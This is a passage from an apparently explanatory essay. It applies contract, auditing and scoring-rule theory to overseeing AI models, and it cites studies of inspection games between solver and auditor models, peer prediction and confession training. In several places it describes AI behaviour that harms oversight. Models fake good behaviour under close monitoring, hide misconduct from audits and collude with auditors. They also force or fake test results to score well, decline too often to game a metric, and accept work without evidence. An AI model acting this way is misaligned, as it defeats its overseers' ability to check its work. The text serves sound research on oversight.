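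A principal may require an agent to pass each test separately instead of scoring it on a combination of measures. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) compares giving two tests at once with giving them one after another. An agent can change its attributes before each test, and the principal approves it only if it passes both. The principal wants to approve as many qualified agents as possible without ever approving an unqualified one.

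The best procedure depends on whether the changes are real.

| What the agent changes | Best tests | Best procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Only its appearance | Stricter than the true requirements | One after another, in a fixed order |
| Its real attributes | Equal to the true requirements | Both at once |

Faking can be easier when tests are given one at a time. In Qiu and Shan's banking example, a bank buys liquid assets before a test of liquidity, then sells them before a test of leverage. It could not do both if the tests were simultaneous. Sequential testing can still be the better choice. Under any procedure, tests strict enough to exclude unqualified agents also exclude some qualified ones, and a fixed order lets more of the qualified agents pass. This is another case of productive falsification, with two requirements.

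If agents really improve, the tests don't need to be stricter, because anyone who changes enough to pass has become qualified. Giving both tests at once ensures that agents meet both requirements at the same time. Under mild conditions, giving them in a random order works just as well.

Qiu and Shan write about interviews, regulation and data classification. For a language model, the two requirements might be answering legitimate questions and refusing dangerous ones, which can conflict. A developer training a model hopes for real improvement, and under the theory it should reward both qualities together, at the level it wants. For a final check on a model that may only be imitating these qualities, under the theory it should use higher thresholds and separate tests. But the developer may not know whether training has produced real improvement or imitation.

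### Testing over a long trial

A principal can also keep testing until it is confident. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), an agent is permanently either good or bad, and the principal can hire it, fire it or keep it on probation at a cost. During probation the principal chooses how often two kinds of conclusive evidence, passes and fails, arrive. A pass can occur only when the agent makes an effort, and a fail only when it doesn't. The good agent always makes an effort, and the bad one can imitate it at a cost of c per unit of time.

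If the tests are too intensive, the bad agent will imitate the good one, and the principal learns nothing. To keep the bad agent from doing this, the tests must satisfy

λ_pass(H − V) + λ_fail(V − F) ≤ c.

λ_pass and λ_fail are the rates at which passes and fails arrive, H and F are the bad agent's payoffs if hired or fired, and V is its expected payoff from remaining on probation. The left side is what the agent would gain from effort, through more passes and fewer fails. Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget.

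Suppose that H is 1, F is −1 and c is 0.2 per month. The principal can then use either of these tests at most this often:

| Bad agent's expected payoff V | Highest rate for a test that gives only fails | Highest rate for a test that gives only passes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1 a month | 0.11 a month |
| 0 | 0.2 a month | 0.2 a month |
| 0.8 | 0.11 a month | 1 a month |

When the agent already expects to be fired, it loses little from a fail, so the principal can look for failures often without making imitation worthwhile. Similarly, the principal can look for successes often when the agent expects to be hired and so gains little from a pass. Cetemen and Dilmé show that the principal looks for only one kind of evidence at a time, except when its belief would stay the same if no news arrived.

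Once probation begins, the principal eventually hires only good agents and fires only bad ones, but these decisions take time. With tests that give only passes, the principal hires good agents sooner but takes longer to fire bad ones. Tests that give only fails have the opposite effect. If imitation is easy and probation is expensive, the principal does better to decide at once and risk a mistake.

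This principal cannot commit to its future tests or decisions. If it could, it would keep the test constant throughout probation. For example, with a test that can produce fails but never passes, it would still not hire the agent even after becoming almost certain that the agent was good. Without commitment, it would hire the agent at that point, and a bad agent could take advantage of that.

The field studies that Cetemen and Dilmé cite show that people respond to such stakes. Teachers on probation, for instance, were absent less often when schools had more freedom to dismiss them. These studies don't test the paper's advice about which evidence to look for.

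By analogy, a developer that monitors a new AI model very closely may see only good behaviour, even if the model would behave badly with less supervision. A longer trial with lighter monitoring could reveal more. But the principal in Cetemen and Dilmé's model doesn't value effort in itself and loses nothing when a bad agent shirks, apart from the cost of probation. A developer whose AI model is already doing real work benefits from good behaviour even when it is faked, and may suffer serious harm from a single failure. That developer would have to weigh what it learns from lighter monitoring against the damage a bad model could do during the trial.

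## Auditing and penalties

A principal that tests an agent lightly can limit the damage by investigating some of its work and penalising any misconduct it finds. In the three-grade test, detection only lowered the value of a grade, whereas a penalty can outweigh everything the agent gains from misconduct. The economic theory of such penalties grew out of the study of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when it offers them more than their other options, and asked how often society should catch offenders and how severely it should punish them.

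### The deterrence condition

In Becker's model, an offence brings in an income Y, and a convicted offender bears a punishment worth f in money. If p is the chance of conviction, the offender's expected utility is

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this is worth Y − pf, so the offence pays only if Y exceeds pf. In an audit, the principal must first decide to look and must then find the misconduct. Let p now be the audit rate, d the chance that an audit detects misconduct, F the penalty and G the gain from misconduct. The agent has no reason to misbehave if

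p · d · F ≥ G.

Suppose that misconduct gains the agent 1 and that the penalty is 5.

| Share of misconduct that an audit detects | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| All | 0.2 |
| Half | 0.4 |
| A fifth | 1 |
| Less than a fifth | No rate is enough |

In the last row, the agent expects to gain from misconduct even if the principal audits everything. More audits of the same quality can't deter it, so the principal must improve the audits, raise the penalty or reduce the gain.

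F includes everything the agent loses by being caught, so a principal who cannot impose fines can still create a penalty by paying well for honest work. Suppose honest work earns 4, undetected misconduct earns 5 and detected misconduct earns nothing. The gain from misconduct is 1 and F is 5, as in the table. If honest work earned only 1 and undetected misconduct earned 2, F would be 2, and the principal would have to audit half the work even with perfect detection.

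A penalty of 500 with an audit rate of 0.002 deters a risk-neutral agent as well as a penalty of 5 with an audit rate of 0.2. Catching offenders is expensive, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. Becker concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish them very heavily.

He also gives reasons why real societies might not do this. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Offenders who like risk respond more to a percentage increase in the chance of conviction than to the same percentage increase in punishment, and studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually found this pattern. In theory, an AI model that maximises its average reward is indifferent to risk, but a penalty that almost never occurs in training may not change its behaviour, for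 reasons given in a later section.

### Audits that make mistakes

An audit may also condemn honest work. If this happens in a share q of audits of honest work, an honest agent loses pqF on average and a dishonest one loses pdF. Only the difference deters, so the condition becomes

p · (d − q) · F ≥ G.

With a detection rate of one half and a false-alarm rate of one tenth, the audit rate in the example must rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Honest agents then lose 0.25 on average. If the principal raises the penalty and lowers the audit rate to match, the average loss stays the same, but fewer honest agents are penalized and each of them loses more.

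*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds another source of error. An agent that tries to answer correctly may fail, and one that doesn't try may be right by luck. If each happens with probability ε, the left side of the condition is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With ε at 0.1, the audit rate in the example must rise again, to 0.625.

These errors happen by chance, but an agent may also deliberately mislead the auditor. Suppose it can spend k on hiding its misconduct, which lowers the detection rate from d to d′. To deter hidden misconduct, the principal needs

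k + p · d′ · F ≥ G.

Deterrence therefore depends on both the falsification cost and the expected penalty. Suppose again that the gain is 1 and the penalty is 5, that audits detect all unhidden misconduct, and that hiding it costs 0.3 and lowers detection to a fifth. Auditing 20 per cent of the work would deter open misconduct, but an agent that hid its misconduct would still make a net gain of 0.5. The principal would have to audit 70 per cent to deter both. If hiding prevented all detection, only a falsification cost of at least 1 would deter the agent, whatever the audit rate or penalty.

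Larger penalties also give an agent more reason to hide misconduct. At an audit rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 5, an agent that has already misbehaved lowers its expected penalty by 0.8 if it hides the misconduct, which is more than the 0.3 cost of hiding. With a penalty of 1, hiding would save only 0.16, so the agent wouldn't do it. A developer that raises penalties without making its audits harder to fool may therefore cause agents to hide their misconduct better.

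### Why debt needs few audits

So far the principal has decided whether to audit without considering the agent's report. In Townsend's model of costly state verification, the decision depends on the report, and the resulting contract resembles ordinary debt, with the party whose income is hidden as the borrower and the other party as the lender.

The borrower must pay the same amount, C, for every income that the contract leaves unaudited, because nobody checks those reports. For incomes that do trigger an audit, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than C, or the borrower would pay C to avoid the audit. Townsend shows that, under some further assumptions, the best contract requires audits only for incomes below a certain level, where a risk-averse borrower most needs to pay less.

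Suppose C is 40, an audit costs 5, and an audited borrower keeps 10. A borrower with an income of 70 pays 40 and keeps 30, so it has no reason to ask for an audit. A borrower with an income of 30 asks for one and keeps 10, and the lender receives the 15 left after the audit cost. Borrowers ask for an audit only when their income is below 50. In effect, the borrower promises a fixed sum and defaults when income is low, and the audit corresponds to bankruptcy proceedings.

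The same contract describes insurance with a deductible. C is then the premium, and the policyholder doesn't claim for small losses because the contract pays nothing for them. By contrast, a company share entitles its owner to part of the profit at every level, so outside shareholders have to verify profits in good years as well as bad.

A coding agent has an incentive to exaggerate its success, whereas Townsend's borrower has an incentive to understate his income. Applied to coding, Townsend's argument implies that the developer should give the same reward for every report it doesn't check, including an admission of failure, and a higher reward only for work that passes an audit.

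### Auditing at random

Under Townsend's basic contract, the principal audits a given report either always or never. Townsend shows that the parties can do better by making some audits random, and acknowledges that this weakens his explanation of debt. If the principal audits every claim of low income and punishes liars, lying may leave the agent much worse off than honesty. The principal can then audit a random subset of these claims without making lying worthwhile, which saves audit costs.

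Kim Border and Joel Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) developed the theory of random audits. Agarwal and colleagues credit these two papers and Townsend's with showing when the best audits are random and depend on the agent's report. Crescenzi's *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification* (2013) derives the standard results in a model with two possible incomes. The principal audits only claims of low income, takes everything from an agent it catches lying, and leaves an agent with a high income just enough to make honesty worthwhile.

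Suppose that income is either 20 or 100, and that the agent owes 20 in the first case and 40 in the second. An agent with 100 that claims to have 20 pays only 20 if the principal doesn't audit, but loses all 100 if it does. If the principal audits a share α of low claims, honesty is best when

100α + 20(1 − α) ≥ 40,

which requires α to be at least 0.25. The principal therefore needs to audit only a quarter of the low claims.

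Suppose the agent may also have a middle income of 60, on which it owes 30. The principal must still audit a quarter of the claims to have 20, but only a seventh of the claims to have 60, since a false claim of 60 saves the agent less. It need not audit claims of 100. Townsend conjectured that audits should become less frequent in this way as reported income rises.

These audit rates depend on how much the agent can lose. If a liar could lose 1,000 instead of 100, the principal could audit about 2 per cent of the cases in which the agent claims to have 20. Townsend notes that the rate can approach zero when there is no limit to how much the agent can suffer, which is similar to Becker's argument for rare but heavy punishment.

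### When the principal cannot commit to auditing

Crescenzi explains a weakness of random audits. If the scheme works, every report is true, so each audit costs money and finds nothing. Once the reports are in, the principal would rather skip the audits, and the agent can foresee this and start lying.

In the two-income example, suppose that the incomes are equally likely, an audit costs 10 and the payments stay the same. By Crescenzi's formulas, one in seven agents with a high income now lies, whereas none did before, and one in eight claims of low income is false. Exposing a false claim brings in an extra 80, so auditing a low claim brings in 10 on average, which equals the cost of the audit. The principal is therefore willing to audit a quarter of the low claims, the same share as before.

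A developer can often restore its commitment to auditing by having a program choose the sample and run the audits. This is harder if audits take up experts' time. Economists have also proposed delegating the audits to a supervisor who is paid separately. Agarwal and colleagues note that this can restore commitment but gives the supervisor and the agent a chance to collude.

### An auditor that responds to rewards

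Agarwal and colleagues study a version in which the supervisor is a language model that is also in training. One model, the solver, answers questions, and a second, the auditor, decides whether to send each answer for checking. The developer sets the rewards for both. Economists call this kind of contest an inspection game.

Let *h* be the share of the solver's answers that are honest and *a* the share that the auditor checks. In the simplest version, checks are always accurate. The solver gains an extra Ω, the temptation, from misconduct and loses R, the penalty gap, if a check exposes it. The auditor gains B for each catch, loses K on every check and loses a further L if the checked answer is honest.

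The solver is indifferent between honesty and misconduct when *a*R = Ω. The auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when (1 − h)B − hL − K = 0. Solving these two equations gives the equilibrium:

- honesty: h = (B − K)/(B + L)
- auditing: *a* = Ω/R

In any other combination, one side would do better by changing its strategy. If the solver were always honest, the auditor would save money by not checking. The solver would then gain by misbehaving, which would make checking worthwhile again.

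The solver is honest half the time and the auditor checks 20 per cent of answers when the temptation is 1, the penalty gap is 5, the catch reward is 3, and checks and false alarms cost 1 each. The table shows what happens when the developer changes one number at a time.

| Change | Honest | Checked | Dishonest and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 10 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
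| Catch reward raised to 9 | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Cost of a check cut to 0.2 | 70% | 20% | 24% |

Doubling the penalty gap halves how often the auditor checks the solver but doesn't make the solver more honest, so more misconduct goes unchecked. The political scientist George Tsebelis described this result in 1990, and Agarwal and colleagues call it the "paradox of penalties". Only the auditor's rewards and costs affect how honest the solver is.

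Becker's condition also requires an audit rate of 20 per cent. A developer that could commit to auditing slightly more often than this would make the solver completely honest. Without commitment, the audit rate settles where the solver is indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the solver is honest only often enough to make the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing.

Laboratory experiments with people support part of the theory. According to Agarwal and colleagues, higher penalties reduce inspection, but they also reduce offending, contrary to the theory. Agarwal and colleagues argue that developers should judge a scheme by what the trained models do, not by the formula, because people don't follow the equilibrium exactly.

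### Limits of rewarding the auditor

The table suggests that developers should reward auditors generously for catching misconduct. The reward needed rises steeply with the level of honesty, reaching 39 for 95 per cent honesty in the example. Agarwal and colleagues show that such large rewards can backfire when checks are sometimes wrong. They consider an auditor that earns its reward whenever the final judge rules against an answer, even wrongly. If the judge wrongly condemns 10 per cent of honest answers, an auditor that earns more than 19 per ruling against the solver would gain by sending every answer for checking, even if the solver were always honest. The solver would be honest, but the developer would have to pay for a check on every answer.

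The auditor can also help the solver by not flagging its errors. As a defence, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every flagged answer and a random share ρ of the unflagged ones. Neither model knows which unflagged answers the judge will see. When the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, the developer can penalise both models.

Suppose the auditor flags 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, the judge condemns 90 per cent of the wrong answers it reviews and 10 per cent of the right ones, and ρ is 10 per cent. The judge then reviews 64 per cent of wrong answers and 19 per cent of right ones. With a penalty gap of 5, the solver's expected penalty is about 2.8 higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, which is more than enough to outweigh a temptation of 1. If the auditor never flags anything, the difference falls to 0.4, which is too small. Random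 review would still show the developer that errors were getting through, but ρ would have to be at least 25 per cent for random review alone to deter them.

Random review also lets the developer estimate how often the solver is wrong. The judge sees only a tenth of the unflagged answers, so the developer should count each of those ten times. The estimates rely on the judge's verdicts and don't correct for the judge's mistakes.

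As a related safeguard, the economist David Rahman proposed in 2012 that the principal occasionally arrange a violation to see whether the monitor reports it. A developer could similarly insert known errors into the answers an auditor receives. This would work only if the auditor couldn't tell these errors from real ones.

### An experiment with two coding models

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a solver and an auditor together on programming problems, starting both from copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The solver could write a Python program or decline to answer. The auditor saw the problem and the program, and could either stay silent or write one test designed to expose an error. The benchmark's own tests showed whether the program was correct.

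Learning generally does not settle into the equilibrium of the inspection game, so Agarwal and colleagues had a controller change the rewards during training. In each of 80 rounds, the controller picked one of eight reward tables, and first the solver and then the auditor trained on it. The controller favoured tables that had recently produced good results, but kept trying the others. It scored results as 1 for a correct answer that the auditor accepted, 0.5 for an error that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error that the auditor missed.

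They compared this method with three others. The first trained only the solver, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. The second trained both models with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. The third also trained both models but always used the default reward table, on which the controller's seven other tables were based.

They measured hallucination as the share of all responses that were incorrect programs. This is broader than the usual meaning of the word because it includes ordinary bugs. A solver can lower this share by declining to answer. They measured it on 200 problems held out of training, with eight responses to each, and on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent programming-contest problems.

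| Method | Incorrect programs, held-out problems | Incorrect programs, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62% | 85% |
| Solver alone | 62% | Not given here |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 61% | 84% |
| Fixed default table | 60% | Not given here |
| Changing rewards | 29% | 57% |

On the held-out problems, the rate under changing rewards was 52 per cent lower than under the best other method. On LiveCodeBench, it was 32 per cent lower than under fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

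Most of the improvement seems to come from declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the final solver to attempt every problem, it failed 58 per cent of the held-out problems and 85 per cent of those on LiveCodeBench, close to the rates before training. But the problems it would have declined were mostly ones it could not solve. When forced to answer them, it failed 86 per cent on the held-out set and 99 per cent on LiveCodeBench. A model that declines when it is likely to be wrong is useful even if it writes no better code.

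A solver can also decline too often. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and it did worse on a version of the controller's score than the untrained model. In another run, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone, with a reward of 0.1 for declining. It declined 97.5 per cent of the held-out problems, answered 1 per cent with incorrect programs and solved only 1.5 per cent. This model would rank best of all on hallucination rate alone, even though it is nearly useless.

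### What the comparison leaves open

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the improvement to changing the rewards as the models learn, but the reward tables suggest a simpler explanation. In two of the three comparison methods, the solver earned nothing for declining and nothing for a wrong answer, so it had no reason to decline. Under the default table, it earned 0.1 for declining and 0.1 for a wrong answer that the auditor missed, which gave it a reason to decline only while the auditor was catching errors.

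Over the 80 rounds, the average reward in the controller's tables was about 0.17 for declining and 0.02 for an uncaught wrong answer. A fixed table with these average rewards might have trained the solver to decline just as well. The controller also showed little preference among the eight tables. It used each one between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.26 to 0.28. Comparisons with a fixed average table and with tables picked at random would show whether the controller's choices mattered.

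The run with the default table comes closest to the failure the theory predicts. By round 46, the auditor was staying silent 99.7 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver becoming more competent, which left the auditor too little incentive to keep looking. Yet about 60 per cent of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training. In the inspection game, an error rate that high would make the auditor start checking again if the reward for a catch were large enough. The default table also deducted 2 points for an invalid test and gave only 1 for a catch, so an auditor that often wrote invalid tests could have learned to stay silent for that reason alone.

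The main comparison uses one training run per method and a model that is small by 2026 standards. A run with an even smaller auditor, of 3 billion parameters, also reached a positive score, a mildly encouraging sign that a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. But most of the progress came from the solver. When Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, later solvers generally did better, while auditors stopped improving after about a quarter of the run.

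The experiment also gave the developer information that the theory assumes it lacks. Because the benchmark's tests checked every program, a correct answer earned the solver a reward of 1 even when the auditor reported nothing, while an uncaught error earned much less. In the inspection game, an unchecked answer earns the same reward whether or not it is honest. A developer training a model on legal advice or research summaries would usually be in that position, and would depend on the auditor far more than the developer in this experiment did.

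## Scoring rules and cross-checked reports

In an audit, the principal spends resources inspecting the work itself. Sometimes it can get honest reports with fewer resources by comparing them with something it will see anyway, such as a later event or another agent's report.

### Paying for a forecast

Suppose a coding agent reports a probability q that its patch will pass a set of hidden tests. Let x be 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. A reward of 1 − |x − q| encourages overconfidence, even though it is higher when the forecast is closer to the result. If the agent's actual estimate is 0.6, its expected reward is 0.52 for reporting 0.6 and 0.6 for reporting 1.

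The quadratic score, 1 − (x − q)², doesn't have this fault. If the agent believes that the chance is p, its expected score is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. With p at 0.6, an honest forecast scores 0.76 on average and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.67. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that language models already train on this rule when they learn to predict text.

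A rule stays proper if the principal multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the principal can raise the stakes until careful forecasting is worth the effort. An agent that finds out in advance whether the patch will pass can forecast 0 or 1 and always score 1. Finding out therefore adds 0.24 to the expected score of an agent that would otherwise forecast 0.6, or 2.4 if the principal multiplies the scores by ten.

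### Forecasters who change the outcome

This argument takes p as given, which means assuming that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly.

An agent that can make sure the patch passes can forecast 1 and score 1, which also gains it 0.24. Rewriting the test record earns the same score as repairing the code. The agent stays honest only if forcing or faking the outcome costs it more than 0.24. In general the gain is p(1 − p), which is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. Higher stakes make the problem worse, since multiplying the scores by ten raises the gain from manipulation to 2.4.

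The agent gains just as much by making the patch fail and forecasting 0, and breaking code is usually easier than fixing it. Either way the forecast is accurate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would judge the agent to be an excellent forecaster.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a market for predicting terrorist attacks may reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may reward sabotage. They characterise the proper scoring rules that give forecasters no reason to cause such harm. For example, suppose the principal adds a bonus of 1 to the quadratic score whenever the patch passes. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still best. An honest agent's expected score becomes 1 + p², which rises with p, so the agent never gains by sabotaging the patch. But an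 agent at p = 0.6 now gains 0.64 by faking a pass, compared with 0.24 without the bonus. The bonus therefore suits an agent that could cause a failure but couldn't fake a pass. Shi and colleagues also prove that with n forecasters, preventing harmful incentives can multiply the principal's payments by roughly n in the worst case.

A forecast can also change the outcome simply because people read it. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is q, the chance of a run becomes

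f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. The quadratic score gives these results:

| Forecast of a run | Chance after publication | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

The first three forecasts are honest, but the system scores highest by predicting a bank run with certainty. That forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it makes the outcome more predictable, and the bank probably fails.

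Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 100 per cent. Its error is bounded, and the bound grows with how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. If that effect is limited, a principal can design a scoring rule for yes-or-no questions that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the principal likes, but no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

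Two other remedies change more than the scoring formula. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson) considers a principal that asks for a prediction of what would happen under each available action and then chooses one. A single forecaster would steer the principal towards the most predictable action. If two forecasters compete and each receives its own score minus the other's, a predictable action helps both equally, so neither gains by steering.

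The training method also affects whether a forecaster ends up at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster does so if the developer repeatedly collects outcomes and retrains it, treating the outcomes as given each time. Such training rewards the forecaster for fitting the outcomes but not for causing them.

### Scoring one report against another

Some facts never become public, such as whether a reviewer sincerely thought an essay was good. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, propose peer prediction for these cases, which scores each agent's report by how well it predicts another agent's.

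In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Users have a good experience with 85 per cent of good products and 45 per cent of bad ones. A user should therefore expect the next user to have a good experience with a probability of 0.71 after a good experience of their own, and still 0.54 after a bad one. If the principal paid users for matching the next user's report, a user with a bad experience would hide it, because the next user would still be more likely to report a good one.

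The principal instead turns each report into a forecast. It treats "good" as a forecast of 0.71 that the other user will say "good", and "bad" as a forecast of 0.54. It then applies a proper scoring rule. Miller and colleagues use the logarithmic rule, and the quadratic rule leads to the same conclusion. If the other user is honest, the expected scores are:

| User's experience | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
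|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Bad | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Honesty is best in both rows, but only by 0.03, so the principal may need to raise the stakes before anyone will bother.

The scheme requires different experiences to lead to different beliefs about other users, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. It also assumes that users' experiences are related only through the product's quality, that everyone starts with the same beliefs, and that the principal knows those beliefs.

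Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) drops the last requirement. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The scheme rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If the product in the example is bad and users answer honestly, 55 per cent would report a bad experience, but their average prediction would be below 40 per cent. The answer "bad" therefore earns a reward, even though users expected "good" to be more common.

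There is some evidence that this works on people. In experiments reported in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and one-third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the made-up items, and paying participants according to their scores made them more truthful.

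### Agents with something to gain from lying

Many agents benefit from the decision that follows their report, whereas product reviewers usually do not. Miller and colleagues credit Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean (1988), among others, with showing that payments can generally get agents to reveal private information when their information is correlated.

In the earlier example of a buyer and a supplier, the buyer gained 25 on average when it knew the supplier's cost but only 20 when it didn't. Suppose it now buys separately from two such suppliers, whose costs match 80 per cent of the time. It goes back to ordering 8 units from a low-cost supplier and 6 from a high-cost one, and pays each one exactly the cost it reports. A low-cost supplier could then gain 12 by reporting a high cost.

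To prevent this, the buyer attaches a bet to every report of a high cost. The supplier making the report receives 4 if the other supplier also reports a high cost, and pays 16 if the other doesn't.

- A supplier with a high cost expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.
- A supplier with a low cost that lies expects 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 16 = −12.

The bet cancels the gain from lying and costs an honest supplier nothing on average. The buyer again gains 25 from each supplier, and the agency rent disappears.

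The bet works only if the buyer knows the correlation between the suppliers' costs accurately and the suppliers can afford to lose. If their costs matched 51 per cent of the time, the stakes would have to be a gain of 294 or a loss of 306 for the supplier. A model in training can't go bankrupt, so a developer could impose large penalties, but it would still have to estimate how closely two models' private information matches.

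### Agreement without information

Honesty is an equilibrium in these schemes, meaning that no agent gains by lying while the others are honest. Other equilibria may give the agents more, and the principal learns nothing from the two that follow. If both users in the product example always say "good", each scores 0.92, compared with an average of 0.78 for honesty. If both suppliers always claim high costs, each wins its bet, and a low-cost supplier also keeps the extra 12.

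Human raters would need a way to coordinate on such a strategy. Copies of one model might do so without communicating, because each is likely to settle on the same answer. An equilibrium also protects only against one agent changing its behaviour alone, but training changes all the copies at once because they share parameters. If the developer rewards the copies for their combined score, training will favour "always good".

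Copies can also mislead the principal without colluding. If two copies of a model overlook the same fault in a program, they will honestly agree that it is sound. This violates the assumption in peer prediction that reports are related only through the program's quality, because the copies' reports are also related through a shared weakness.

*PROVE* (2026) describes a similar drift among language-model agents that check each other's work. An agent that accepts another agent's work without evidence earns an expected reward of 10p, where p is the chance that the work is right, and one that rejects it earns 10(1 − p). The models in the study succeeded 87 per cent of the time, so blind acceptance earned 8.7 and blind rejection 1.3. A penalty for accepting wrong work would have to exceed about 57 to make blind acceptance worse than blind rejection, because it would apply to only 13 per cent of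 the work. The penalty needed grows without limit as agents become more competent. Of 100 agents, 98 had written themselves a private note relaxing the evidence requirement before they first accepted work without evidence.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer, A_t, is before and after seeing another's, A_s. The participant that wrote A_s scores

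log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

An answer therefore scores well if it helps the expert to predict other answers, and nobody needs to know which answer is correct.

Subtracting the second term should stop agents from raising their scores by being predictable. If everyone always says "good" and the expert knows it, seeing one answer doesn't help predict another, and every score is zero. Qiu and colleagues state that honesty scores at least as high as any other equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs. They also prove an approximate version for models with differing beliefs, which requires large and representative groups of participants and experts.

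This protection depends on the expert adapting to what the participants do. In the product example, honest participants each score about 0.015 on average. If they always say "good" while the expert still assumes they are honest, each scores about 0.09. In the theory, experts earn rewards for accurate predictions, but Qiu and colleagues didn't train the experts in their experiments.

The training experiment used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, with the correct answers removed. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive, and the expert was a model with 135 million parameters. A model was first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second stage restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed, and it worked better than training on the direct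 judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model.

They also tested whether the method could detect deception. Direct judgement did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Their explanation is that a weak expert relies more on the answers it is given, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and scores worse.

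The detailed results are less consistent. In comparisons of honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the pairing. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen participants, it scored higher 77 to 80 per cent of the time when the expert was one of the three smallest models, but only 44 per cent of the time, below chance, with a 3-billion-parameter expert. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

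Collusion is a further weakness that the theorems don't cover. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured deception once at least two participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert did better, since a participant that switched to deception generally lowered its score, even when most of the others were deceptive. These participants deceived because they were instructed to, not because they had learned to by pursuing the score. Qiu and colleagues found the same advantage for weak experts with a model that had learned to mislead during ordinary RLHF.

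### Training models to confess

A developer can also ask a model to report its own misconduct. In December 2025, OpenAI published work by Joglekar and colleagues on training models to write a confession after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), this training rewarded honest confessions separately from the task, and the trained models seldom failed to report misbehaviour.

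Suppose a judge gives a model's report a reward of 1 if it accepts the report as true, and it accepts 90 per cent of true admissions and 70 per cent of false denials. A model that has cheated earns 0.9 on average by admitting it and 0.7 by denying it, so it has an incentive to confess even though the judge misses most lies. If an admission also reduced the task reward by more than 0.2, the model would earn more by denying it. Keeping the two rewards separate prevents this, and is the leniency that Clausen recommends towards bad news that an agent could have hidden. The incentive also disappears if the model can hide the evidence well enough for the judge to accept more than 90 per cent of its denials.

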